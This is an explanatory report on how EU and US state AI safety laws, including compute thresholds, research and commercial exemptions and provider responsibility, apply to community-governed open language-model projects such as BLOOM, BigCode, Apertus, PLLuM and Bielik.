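# How safety rules written for AI companies apply to community-governed open model projects

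## What is a community-governed open model project, and what do rules for AI companies take for granted?

In a community-governed open model project, volunteers, institutions or a nonprofit share decisions about building an AI model, and no single company is in charge. Most build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which are trained on very large collections of text to predict and produce language. Two well-known examples that anyone can download are BLOOM, a multilingual model from a workshop of more than a thousand researchers, and Pythia, a family of research models from the nonprofit EleutherAI.

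Governments have begun to regulate the developers of powerful models, and they mostly have in mind a company that sells access to its model, employs the people who made it and keeps it on its own servers. How well such rules fit a project without an owner depends on who makes the decisions, who pays, and what the builders still control after the model is released. Projects differ on all three, and some are much less communal than their reputation suggests.

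### Open weights, training compute and release

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model without asking its makers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and documentation. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues for publicly funded AI, stress that this difference matters for safety, because outside researchers who have only the weights can observe what a model does but cannot check its developer's claims against the data and training methods. EleutherAI made its Pythia models fully open, and also published snapshots from the middle of training and the order in which the training data was used. The Chinese company DeepSeek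 released only the weights of its R1 model, as a developer at Ant Group told Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) for *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common estimate is 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the words or word fragments in the training text. The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. For example, *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) reports that StarCoderBase, BigCode's model for writing computer code, has 15.5 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which works out at about 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The run took 320,256 GPU-hours on 512 GPUs (the chips that do the training), or about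 26 days. Lawmakers use training compute as a rough stand-in for a model's capability, partly because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model.

Building a model and releasing it are separate acts. Building has an expensive first stage, pre-training, in which the model learns from most of its training text, and a cheaper second stage, post-training, in which developers teach it to follow instructions and may add safeguards. Release usually means uploading the weights to Hugging Face Hub, a model-sharing site owned by the company Hugging Face. A group that releases a model need not have done all of the building. The SpeakLeash Foundation, a Polish nonprofit, makes its Bielik models by further training a base model from the French company Mistral on Polish text. Some projects also build a model without intending it as a product. BigScience, the workshop that built BLOOM,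 told prospective members that ready-to-use models for production were not its goal.

After release, people outside the project can continue developing the model with little additional compute. When BigCode's own members turned StarCoderBase into StarCoder, they trained it on another 35 billion tokens of the programming language Python, which by the same formula added only about 3.5% to the original compute.

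### The forms these projects take

EleutherAI is the usual example of a volunteer collective, although it has largely stopped being one. It began in July 2020 as a Discord server for people who wanted to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open. In early 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, for a time the largest open-source language model, and a year later it incorporated as a nonprofit. Many core members had by then left for jobs or started their own organisations, and EleutherAI said it made the change because few contributors could sustain AI research on top of a forty-hour working week. It now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers, who still work together on a public Discord server with little distinction between them.

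Masakhane, a network for African-language technology, has moved the same way. Researchers started it in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning meeting. *Masakhane* (2020), an early paper on the effort, lists ∀ ("for all") as its first author to represent the whole community. Masakhane reports more than 1,000 participants from 30 African countries and asks newcomers only to follow a code of conduct. A Masakhane Research Foundation now exists alongside the network. It has a board chair and anchors Masakhane's African Languages Hub, with its own managers for grants and finance. The Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025), a grant record, lists one award to the foundation of $4,998,785 over 40 months.

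BigScience was designed to be temporary and ran for about a year and a half from January 2021. It started as a request for computing time on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, according to Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) in *BigScience*. Over 1,200 people registered, according to *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the resulting 176-billion-parameter model, but Akiki and colleagues' map of people with at least one traced contribution shows 308. On the model's information page, BigScience (2022) describes all collaborators as volunteers or people who had an agreement with their employer.

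BigCode copied the idea, but two companies backed it from the start. Hugging Face and the software firm ServiceNow signed a research collaboration agreement and then invited others to join. By May 2023 the project had 675 participants. Hughes and colleagues estimate that the two companies' employees contributed the equivalent of six full-time jobs over the project, and that volunteers contributed at least as much.

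Public consortia have fixed members. OpenGPT-X brought together ten German research centres, universities and companies, led by the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. Its grant agreement set out who did what; the technical university in Dresden, for instance, handled evaluation. Its Teuken-7B model took 800,000 GPU-hours of publicly funded computing. The Swiss AI Initiative likewise relied on the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre to develop its model, Apertus.

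The remaining forms are harder to group. Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) is a nonprofit research institute that makes the OLMo models with its own staff and depends on partners and donors. RWKV grew out of a small community around one developer on EleutherAI's server, and the LF AI & Data Foundation, a neutral body for open-source projects, now hosts it. Marin calls itself an open lab. Its developers propose and review changes to a model in public from the first day, as open-source programmers do with software. A group can also spread training over volunteers' computers, which each do part of the calculation and exchange results over the internet. That removes the need for one big cluster, though somebody still has to choose the data, write the training code and publish the result.

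### Who decides

The fullest evidence on decision-making comes from Linåker and colleagues, who interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects. They began with text-generation models on Hugging Face Hub, kept those whose base model others had adapted more than 100 times, and took the 250 with the most downloads. Community-driven projects were missing from that list, but the researchers knew of several and widened the sample by hand. As a result, 11 of the 17 interviewees represent models added afterwards. The final set includes projects from Meta, Ant Group, the National Library of Norway, EleutherAI, BigScience and Masakhane. Interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes. One researcher coded each transcript by theme, a second reviewed the coding, and the interviewees later checked the findings.

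The study relies on developers' descriptions of their own projects, usually from one person per project, and most of the projects are successful and well known. One of the four researchers works at Hugging Face, which led two of the projects in the sample. The findings on authority are still fairly credible, because they go against the image that people in community projects like to present.

Linåker and colleagues sort the projects into five kinds:

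- company-led projects, such as Meta's Llama
- projects of a single research institute, such as Ai2's OLMo
- projects of several institutes, such as OpenGPT-X
- grassroots projects with a nonprofit sponsor, such as Pythia and Bielik
- grassroots projects with a company sponsor, such as BigScience

These categories can overlap. Aya, a multilingual model with more than 3,000 contributors, came from the nonprofit arm of the company Cohere, and the study lists it under nonprofit sponsorship in one place and company sponsorship in another.

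In the grassroots projects, a small core group made the decisions that mattered most for the model. SpeakLeash has about 100 active members and over 3,500 passive ones on Discord, who collect data, build tools and answer surveys on toxic language, while the founders make the critical decisions about training. EleutherAI's staff make the final decisions about its two main software libraries, because thousands of people rely on them, but let volunteers run their own projects. At BigScience, between 12 and 45 Hugging Face employees worked full-time, and the company's chief scientific officer held final authority. Akiki and colleagues describe BigScience as run by consensus. Both accounts can be true if consensus settled most questions and the final authority was held in reserve, but that authority matters most to anyone trying to identify a responsible person.

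How formally the projects were organised varied more with their source of funding than with their size. AI Singapore, which is based in a university, required contracts for most outside contributions. OpenGPT-X operated under its partnership and grant agreements. EleutherAI's volunteers organised themselves in chat channels. Even the least formal groups tended to professionalise over time. Masakhane, for example, hired a community manager because volunteers kept leaving as their jobs and lives changed.

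On this evidence, several of the best-known projects are only partly community-governed. BigScience and BigCode had very wide participation but were led by companies. Ai2 meets the definition because no company runs it, but it is a single institute that makes its own decisions. EleutherAI today is much like Ai2, except that outsiders can take part. OpenGPT-X shared authority among ten signatories. Marin works in public, which a project can do without sharing the final say.

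Participation also changes over a model's life. Few people take part in pre-training, because it requires rare skills and a large cluster; a SpeakLeash developer said that involving 300 people would be "very unoptimized". During post-training, developers may share weights with a few trusted partners, as Hugging Face did when it gave some startups access to its SmolLM model. After release, almost anyone can take part. For example, the Indonesian company GoTo built a Javanese assistant on AI Singapore's SEA-LION, and a Meta interviewee estimated that people had modified and re-uploaded Llama models some 60,000 times.

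Tan and colleagues argue that developers settle many safety-relevant choices during pre-training and data selection, well before release. If so, they settle them while the group is small and fairly easy to identify. The many contributors who join later can modify the model but can't change how it was originally trained.

Linåker and colleagues also call it striking that safety hardly came up in their interviews. This is weak evidence of neglect, though, because their prepared questions covered collaboration, motives and governance.

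### What company rules take for granted

The company in the lawmaker's picture has six features that a rule can lean on:

- **One legal person.** An authority can send it a letter, sign an agreement with it or fine it.
- **Revenue.** Sales pay for compliance, and they give a measure for deciding which developers are big enough to regulate and how large a fine should be.
- **Employees.** The developer can instruct and train the people who build the model, and those people may need protection if they report a danger.
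- **A management body.** Somebody can approve a safety plan and answer for it.
- **Secret weights.** The developer can guard the model against theft and watch how customers use it.
- **Power to withdraw the product.** If the model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can switch it off.

The last two features are missing for every open-weight model once it is released, whoever made it. Meta has revenue, staff and a board, but it cannot recall a copy of Llama from somebody's hard drive. A project can attach conditions to the download. BigScience, for example, released BLOOM under a licence that forbids listed harmful uses (Jernite, Ilić and colleagues, 2022, *Social Context of LLMs*). Such a licence limits what users may lawfully do but does not technically prevent the forbidden uses. The other four features depend on how a project organises itself, and they differ between forms of project.

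| Form | Example | What is missing, besides control after release |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer collective | EleutherAI before 2023; Masakhane's wider network | No one legal person stands for all the members, and most of them are nobody's employees in this work. |
| Temporary workshop | BigScience | The body that took the decisions breaks up, so no lasting management stays with the model. |
| Company-convened collaboration | BigCode | Two companies and hundreds of outsiders share the work, so no one legal person built the model. |
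| Public consortium | OpenGPT-X; Swiss AI Initiative | Each partner manages its own staff, and public money takes the place of sales. |
| Nonprofit institute | Ai2; EleutherAI today | It has a legal identity, staff and managers, but lives on donations and grants instead of sales revenue. |
| Foundation-hosted project | RWKV | The host is a legal person, but it need not employ or direct the developers. |
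| Openly run lab | Marin | Outsiders who propose changes are not employees, and the work is public even before release. |
| Training over volunteers' computers | Any such run | The participants' machines hold the weights during training, so no one party can keep them secret. |

Some of these gaps close when a project becomes a formal organisation. By incorporating, EleutherAI acquired a legal identity, a payroll and a board of directors, and Masakhane's foundation gives at least part of that network the same. Incorporating does not by itself bring in sales revenue, since the project's purpose is to give the model away. No reorganisation can restore a project's control over weights that other people have already downloaded.

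## Which safety laws reach these projects at all?

Among the main European and American AI safety laws, only the European Union's AI Act reaches community-governed projects of the size seen so far. California, New York and Illinois also regulate developers of powerful models, but their laws start at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, about sixteen times what the Swiss AI Initiative used for Apertus. The AI Act does not apply to a project if its model is small, made purely for scientific research, or released outside any commercial activity. The size limit is easy to check, but the limits on research and commercial activity are much vaguer, and they determine whether the law applies to a nonprofit that gives away a large model.

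### How much compute brings a model under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, roughly whoever develops the model and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The duties apply wherever the provider is based, so a collective in Kenya or the United States that supplies its model to Europeans is covered just as a German consortium is. The duties started on 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission enforces them with fines from 2 August 2026, and providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

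The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and competently performs a wide range of tasks. Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb: a model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (including computer code), or images or video from text. But a model trained with 10^24 FLOP doesn't qualify if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model qualifies even if its training compute is below the threshold.

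The Commission describes 10^23 FLOP as typical for a one-billion-parameter model trained on a lot of data. Such a model would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach that figure, using the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. Bigger models reach it with far less text: a 7-billion-parameter model needs 2.4 trillion tokens, and BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, passed it after about 95 billion, roughly a quarter of the way through its training.

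| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Position under the AI Act's compute lines | Share of the US states' 10^26 line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 12 billion | 300 billion | 2.2 × 10^22 | Below 10^23 | 0.02% |
| StarCoderBase | 15.5 billion | 1 trillion | 9.3 × 10^22 | Just below 10^23 | 0.09% |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 | General-purpose | 0.4% |
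| OLMo 2 32B | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | General-purpose | 1.2% |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | General-purpose | 6.3% |
| A hypothetical 70B model | 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk | 10% |

These estimates cover the main training run and are accurate enough to show which side of a threshold a model falls on, unless it is very close. StarCoderBase is very close, since training on another 75 billion tokens would have put it over. BigCode could also argue that a model for writing code is too narrow to be general-purpose, though the Commission has given no example involving code.

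BLOOM and OLMo 2 came out before August 2025, so they have the later deadline. Apertus was released in September 2025 and had no grace period. A new project with access to a national supercomputer can easily exceed 10^23 FLOP. The models that stay under that threshold are mostly small, older or briefly trained.

According to a footnote in the guidelines, the Commission proposed a lower compute threshold in its public consultation, when its list of reference models included several below 10^23 FLOP. It later dropped those models because academic groups and research nonprofits had trained them only for research, which made them "unrepresentative of models that should be in scope of the AI Act". The Commission evidently doesn't see small research models as its target. But it acted on that view by raising the threshold for everyone, so the footnote offers little reassurance to a research nonprofit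 whose model exceeds the new threshold.

The Commission treats a group that builds on somebody else's model, as SpeakLeash does with Bielik, as a provider only if it changes the model significantly. The rough test is whether the extra training used more than a third of the original model's compute. If the group doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. For a 7-billion-parameter model, that means about 800 billion tokens of additional training. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold for now, and a group that does reach it has to document only its own changes and data.

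### The line for systemic risk

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models and so carries systemic risk. Above that threshold, an open project loses the open-source exemption and must assess risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. A 70-billion-parameter model reaches the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens, since 10^25 ÷ (6 × 70 billion) ≈ 2.4 × 10^13. A successor to Apertus with the same number of parameters could therefore reach it by training on 60% more text than Apertus used.

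A model's developers would know beforehand that it was going to cross the compute threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, and the Commission wants providers to estimate their compute before the large pre-training run begins. A consortium that has applied for time on a public supercomputer will normally have made such an estimate already. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must still track its compute for as long as it develops the model.

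The provider can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities don't match those of the most advanced models. The European Commission treats this standard as rising with the best models, and it will consider benchmark results as well as compute. This should help open projects, because a 70-billion-parameter model that only just crossed 10^25 FLOP would probably be well behind the leading commercial models of 2026, and its makers could present evidence of that. However, the makers bear the burden of proof, and the duties still apply while the Commission considers the case. They also can't use safeguards to support their argument, because the Commission counts safeguards as part of managing a systemic risk that is already present.

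The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, provided its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold.

### Models made only for research

Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Many community-governed projects would describe themselves roughly that way. BigScience was not trying to make a product, and EleutherAI built Pythia so that researchers could study how models learn.

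*What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) offers the most generous reading. The guide was posted on Hugging Face by a group that had also published guidance for open-source developers with the Linux Foundation. It starts from the statute's standard, which exempts developers working "solely" on research, and extends the exemption to work "primarily aimed at releasing the model and associated data as a scientific artifact", notably in academic and nonprofit settings.

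The guide's broad reading goes further than the statute. Article 2(6) requires research to be a model's only purpose, and a model made primarily for research can have other purposes too. The guide is also inconsistent. Its example of an open general-purpose model that does have duties under the Act is OLMo 2, which comes from a nonprofit research institute and fits the description of a scientific artefact about as well as any large model could. The guide also comes from people with a stake in the answer, since Hugging Face hosts open models and led BigScience. The broad reading isn't absurd, but a project would be unwise to rely on it alone.

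The Act has another research exemption that is easy to confuse with the one in Article 2(6). Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. This covers a project's internal experiments and unfinished checkpoints, but once the project places a model on the market, only Article 2(6) could exempt it.

How much the research exemption protects a project probably depends on what the project invites people to do with its model. A company that downloads a research model and builds a product on it doesn't obviously change why the researchers made it. But a project will have trouble claiming that science was its sole purpose if it licenses the model for any commercial use, advertises it for building applications and releases a chat version alongside it.

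A research-only licence would be good evidence of a research purpose, which would support a project's claim to be outside the Act under Article 2(6). But the Commission says such a licence does not count as free and open-source, so if that claim failed, the project could not use the open-source exemption either. A permissive licence preserves the exemption but weakens the Article 2(6) claim. Most fully open projects will prefer a permissive licence for reasons unrelated to the AI Act, and they should probably assume that Article 2(6) is a weak defence for them.

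### When a free release counts as commercial

A project has duties as a provider under the EU AI Act only if it places its model on the EU market. Article 3(10) describes supplying a model on the market as something done "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. Giving the weights away therefore doesn't automatically exempt a project. Whether it is exempt depends on whether the surrounding activity is commercial, which is disputed.

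The European Commission lists a model's first upload to a public hub or repository for direct download as an example of placing it on the market. The Commission's FAQ explains the term as making a model available in the EU for the first time, by download or otherwise, and doesn't mention commercial activity. Taken alone, these passages would cover every sufficiently large model on Hugging Face Hub, regardless of who uploaded it.

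The guide for open-source developers, by contrast, says the Act is unlikely to cover individual hobbyists. It also says that sharing a model on Hugging Face under an open licence, without making money from it, is not automatically commercial. It calls the exact limits "a somewhat open question" and says authorities will probably decide case by case.

The two positions are closer than they look. Right after its list of examples, the Commission says that they should be interpreted in line with Article 3(10) and the Blue Guide, its general handbook on EU product rules, and that each case needs its own assessment. The natural reading is that uploading a model to a repository is one way of placing it on the market, like selling access through an interface, and that the supplier must still be engaged in a commercial activity. Otherwise the reference to commercial activity in Article 3(10) would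 have no effect. The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they aren't binding, and the Court of Justice of the EU, which has the final say, could reject this reading.

The Blue Guide's passage on nonprofits, which the guide for developers quotes, gives the best available test of whether a nonprofit's activity is commercial. Commercial activity means providing goods in a business-related context, and nonprofits can do this too. Authorities should consider how regularly the nonprofit supplies the product, the product's characteristics and the supplier's intentions. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists normally don't count as commercial.

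The projects come out quite differently on this test:

- **A one-off research workshop.** BigScience released one main model, for research, and disbanded. That looks like an occasional supply. The difficulty is that Hugging Face, a company whose business is hosting models, led it.
- **A volunteer network.** Masakhane's volunteers, if they released a large model now and then, would be near the charities and hobbyists that the Blue Guide has in mind.
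- **A nonprofit institute with a regular series.** Ai2 has released one OLMo model after another, and people can build products on them. It sells nothing, but the regularity and the character of the product both count against it.
- **A collaboration that companies convened.** BigCode was free and open to outsiders, but two software firms set it up and a model that writes code is useful to both. A business-related context would be hard to deny.
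- **A public consortium.** OpenGPT-X had companies among its members. A consortium made up only of universities has a better case, unless it promotes its model as infrastructure for industry.

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of software and connected devices, suggests a simpler test. Under its recital 18, supplying free and open-source software is not a commercial activity if the manufacturer doesn't monetise it. If the same held for AI models, nearly every project in the list would be outside the AI Act. The developers' guide treats the recital as a hint, but acknowledges that it is probably not binding for the AI Act.

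There is good reason to think that releasing an open model can count as commercial under the AI Act even if the provider does not monetise it. The Act's open-source exemption is available only to providers that do not monetise their models, and those providers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a training-data summary. If not monetising a model were enough to make its release non-commercial, the Act would not cover these providers, and the two duties would apply to nobody.

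But this argument doesn't show that nonprofits are covered. The remaining duties can apply to companies like Meta and DeepSeek, which release free models as part of their business. So the structure of the Act rules out the "not monetised" test, but the Blue Guide's question about context still applies. On that question, volunteers and university workshops that release a model once have a decent claim to be outside the Act. The status of institutes that release models regularly is uncertain, and collaborations convened by companies are probably covered.

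A project outside Europe could try to avoid the question by keeping its model off the EU market. The Commission accepts this if the developer clearly and unequivocally excludes distribution and use in the EU. If a company then builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company becomes the model's provider. But excluding EU users is unattractive for a project that wants anyone to be able to use its model, and it would hardly fit the Commission's idea of an open licence.

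A project that is unsure whether the Act applies to it may do best to comply. For a qualifying open model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, it needs only a copyright policy and a training-data summary, and the Act's recital 109 encourages even exempt researchers to meet the providers' obligations voluntarily. A project that has already published its training data has most of what it needs for the summary.

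### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July. *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, an overview by the law firm Cooley, lists later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, new prohibited practices, and simplifications and clarifications of scope. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists the main changes as those to deadlines and the powers of supervisory authorities, and describes the Act's basic approach as unchanged. High-risk systems are applications, such as software for screening job candidates, and the Act regulates them separately from general-purpose models.

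The main changes are not about research models or the meaning of commercial activity. But the amendments also clarify some points of scope, so a project that plans to rely on either limit should check the amended wording first.

### Three state laws that start at 10^26 FLOP

The American laws set a much higher threshold. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same figure. A 70-billion-parameter model would have to be trained on about 240 trillion tokens to reach it, and a trillion-parameter model on about 17 trillion.

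All three laws then divide frontier developers by revenue. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had annual gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must publish a safety framework and summarise its risk assessments. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records that legislators raised California's threshold from $100 million while the bill was under discussion and required a less demanding transparency report from smaller frontier developers.

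People sometimes take the revenue line to mean that a nonprofit has no duties at all. That is wrong, because some duties bind a frontier developer of any size:

- It must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, giving a website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models.
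- It must report critical safety incidents to the state, such as a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone.
- In California and Illinois, it must not silence or punish employees responsible for handling such risks when they report a serious danger.

An open project could easily meet the transparency report requirement, because a model card, the information page that usually accompanies released weights, is enough if it includes the listed items.

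The civil penalties for breaking the publication and reporting rules apply only to large frontier developers. A small nonprofit that trained a model with 10^26 FLOP would have legal duties, but the state attorney general could not seek those penalties if it neglected them. In California, its employees could still sue over retaliation.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
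|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who can be a developer | A "person", which the act does not define | Any nongovernmental organisation or group acting in concert, as well as companies and individuals | Same as New York |
| Exemption for universities | None | Accredited ones in New York State, for academic research | None |
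| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Highest penalty, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the much-changed version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The replacement text is the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

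The RAISE Act's university exemption covers only accredited colleges and universities in New York State, and only to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. Some summaries make it sound broader. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, for example, describes accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research as exempt. Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium, has its own exemption. Neither exemption would cover Dresden's technical university or a nonprofit such as EleutherAI.

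The New York and Illinois definitions of a person end with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert", which could cover an unincorporated Discord community. The word "nongovernmental" also suggests that government bodies are excluded. That might exempt a consortium of state-run universities and supercomputing centres, though neither law settles the status of a public university.

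New York's law covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. People there can download and run open-weight models, so this limit would exclude very few public releases.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a transparency report only when a model is deployed, and it doesn't count supplying a model to a third party mainly for research as deployment. California and New York make the same exception for developing and evaluating a model but don't mention research. Illinois's small exception for research suits a project that shares weights with chosen laboratories, but it is hard to apply to a public download because the project can't know what most downloaders want the model for.

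None of the three laws defines gross revenues, so it's unclear whether a nonprofit's grants and donations count. This doesn't matter for EleutherAI or Masakhane, whose budgets are far below $500 million a year, but it could matter for a consortium led by a big university, which may take in more than that from tuition, hospitals and grants.

A community project could most plausibly come near these laws by modifying someone else's frontier model. The 10^26 count includes the original training run as well as later fine-tuning. But the California and New York definitions fairly clearly don't make a group a frontier developer just for adapting a large enough open-weight model, because the person must have used, or intend to use, that much compute. In Illinois, a frontier developer "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model with the required computing power. Most lawyers would probably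 read this the same way, but the text leaves slightly more room for doubt.

California's definitions may also change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", considering views from academics and the open-source community. The legislature noted in the same act that models developed by smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

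### Whether federal law could displace the state laws

Federal law overrides conflicting state law in the United States, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order opposing state AI laws. The order created several ways to challenge laws like New York's, including through the Federal Trade Commission, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

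An executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself. That would take an act of Congress, a valid agency rule made under powers granted by Congress, or a court ruling that strikes the statute down. In March 2026, Cooley still described the states as leading in the absence of federal legislation. Illinois added its own law despite the order, and Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. All three states let developers meet the incident-reporting rules through an equivalent federal standard once the state has designated one.

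Federal pre-emption of state laws would currently change little for community-governed projects, because even Apertus, the largest real model in the compute table, reaches only about 6% of the states' threshold. It would not affect the AI Act, which applies to American projects that place their models on the EU market.

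## Who is legally responsible when many people and institutions build one model?

Under the EU's AI Act, the duties for a general-purpose model fall on its provider, roughly whoever publishes the model under their own name. People who only helped to build it have no duties of their own. When a group builds a model, the European Commission expects that the group's coordinator will usually be the provider. This is easy to apply when one registered organisation clearly leads, harder for the BigCode project, which two companies led together, and hardest for volunteers who never formed an organisation. No court appears to have ruled on the question yet, so any conclusion about a particular project is an interpretation of the Act.

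### What makes someone a provider

Under Article 3(3), a provider can be a natural or legal person, a public authority, an agency or some "other body". To count as one, it must develop a general-purpose model, or have one developed, and place it on the market under its own name or trademark.

The list of possible providers is broad. A natural person is an individual human being, and a legal person is an organisation that can own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own right, such as a company, foundation or university. "Other body" presumably covers more than these, and an unregistered group with a name, members and a way of making decisions might qualify. But the definition has no test for how organised a group must be.

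The rest of the definition is narrower and excludes a linguist who cleaned data for BLOOM, because the linguist helped to develop the model but didn't publish it. Someone who did none of the technical work can still be a provider, because the words "has developed" cover having another party develop the model. In one of the European Commission's examples, a party that commissions a model and then places it on the market is the provider.

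Whoever counts as the provider under the AI Act isn't necessarily the one who must pay if the model harms somebody. The Commission says its guidelines apply only to the AI Act and not to other EU laws, including those on liability.

### The Commission's rule for consortia

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover the case where a collaborative or consortium has various people or organisations develop a model for it and then places the model on the market. The provider is "usually the coordinator", but it might be the collaborative or consortium itself. The Commission says this must be assessed case by case in line with Article 3(3).

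The example doesn't define "coordinator." In EU research grants, the coordinator is formally the partner that deals with the funder, distributes the money and collects the other partners' reports. That partner may have had little to do with training the model. In a less formal project, the coordinator could be whoever convened it, had the final say or controlled the account that released the weights.

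The coordinator rule also fits awkwardly with the Act's wording. Article 3(3) refers to the name on the model, and a model built by a group often carries the group's name. A literal reading therefore favours the group as provider and leaves the coordinator as the fallback, which reverses the Commission's order. The Commission's order is more practical because a coordinator normally has an address, staff and a bank account, while a consortium often has none of these. But the Court of Justice could prefer the literal reading.

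The partners can settle only part of this by contract. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, on the explanatory website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, says that responsibility depends on "the facts and contractual arrangements", although the Commission's example doesn't mention contracts. A consortium agreement is useful evidence of who was in charge. It can also require partners to describe the data they supplied, or to repay the coordinator for a fine they caused. But it can't stop the Commission from pursuing the coordinator first, because the Commission isn't a party to the agreement.

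### Whom projects have named so far

Projects have begun to identify who is legally responsible themselves, because the training-data summary that every provider must publish has a field for the provider's name. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin collects these summaries, and its *GPAI Training Transparency* covers 80 of them, mostly from companies. Seven of the listed models, from four families, were released by foundations, public consortia or communities.

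| Model | Who built it | Named provider | What the provider is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | SpeakLeash Foundation | A registered Polish foundation |
| PLLuM-12B | A consortium led by the research institute NASK | Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs | A public authority |
| Apertus 1.5 | Two universities, a supercomputing centre and others | Swiss National AI Institute | A joint institute of the two universities |
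| Luciole | The OpenLLM France community | OpenLLM France | A community led by a company |

Bielik is the simplest case. The SpeakLeash foundation's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) identifies the foundation by its address and Polish register numbers. Volunteers developed an earlier version of the model on a public supercomputer, according to Science in Poland's *We assume that business will use our AI responsibly*. The summary for the new version doesn't list individuals, so an authority with a complaint would write to the foundation.

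PLLuM, a family of Polish models for public administration, shows why the words "has developed" matter. Six organisations led by Wrocław University of Science and Technology carried out the first project. OPI PIB, one of the six, reports in *PLLuM* that they worked on behalf of the Ministry of Digital Affairs, which supervised the project and owns all the results. *Launch of the New PLLuM Language Models*, from the Institute of Slavic Studies of the Polish Academy of Sciences, reports that the ministry then commissioned newer models from a different consortium, led by NASK. The model card, HIVE AI's *PLLuM*, records a subsidy of about 18.5 million złoty under a contract signed in March 2025. The models are on the ministry's Hugging Face account, and AIAL's *PLLuM 2512 Base* lists the ministry as provider.

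Applied strictly, the coordinator rule would have made the university in Wrocław responsible for the first models and NASK for the next. The ministry fits Article 3(3) better than either, since it commissioned the models, owns the results and publishes them. Holding the ministry responsible is also practical because the responsible body stays the same when the consortium's members change.

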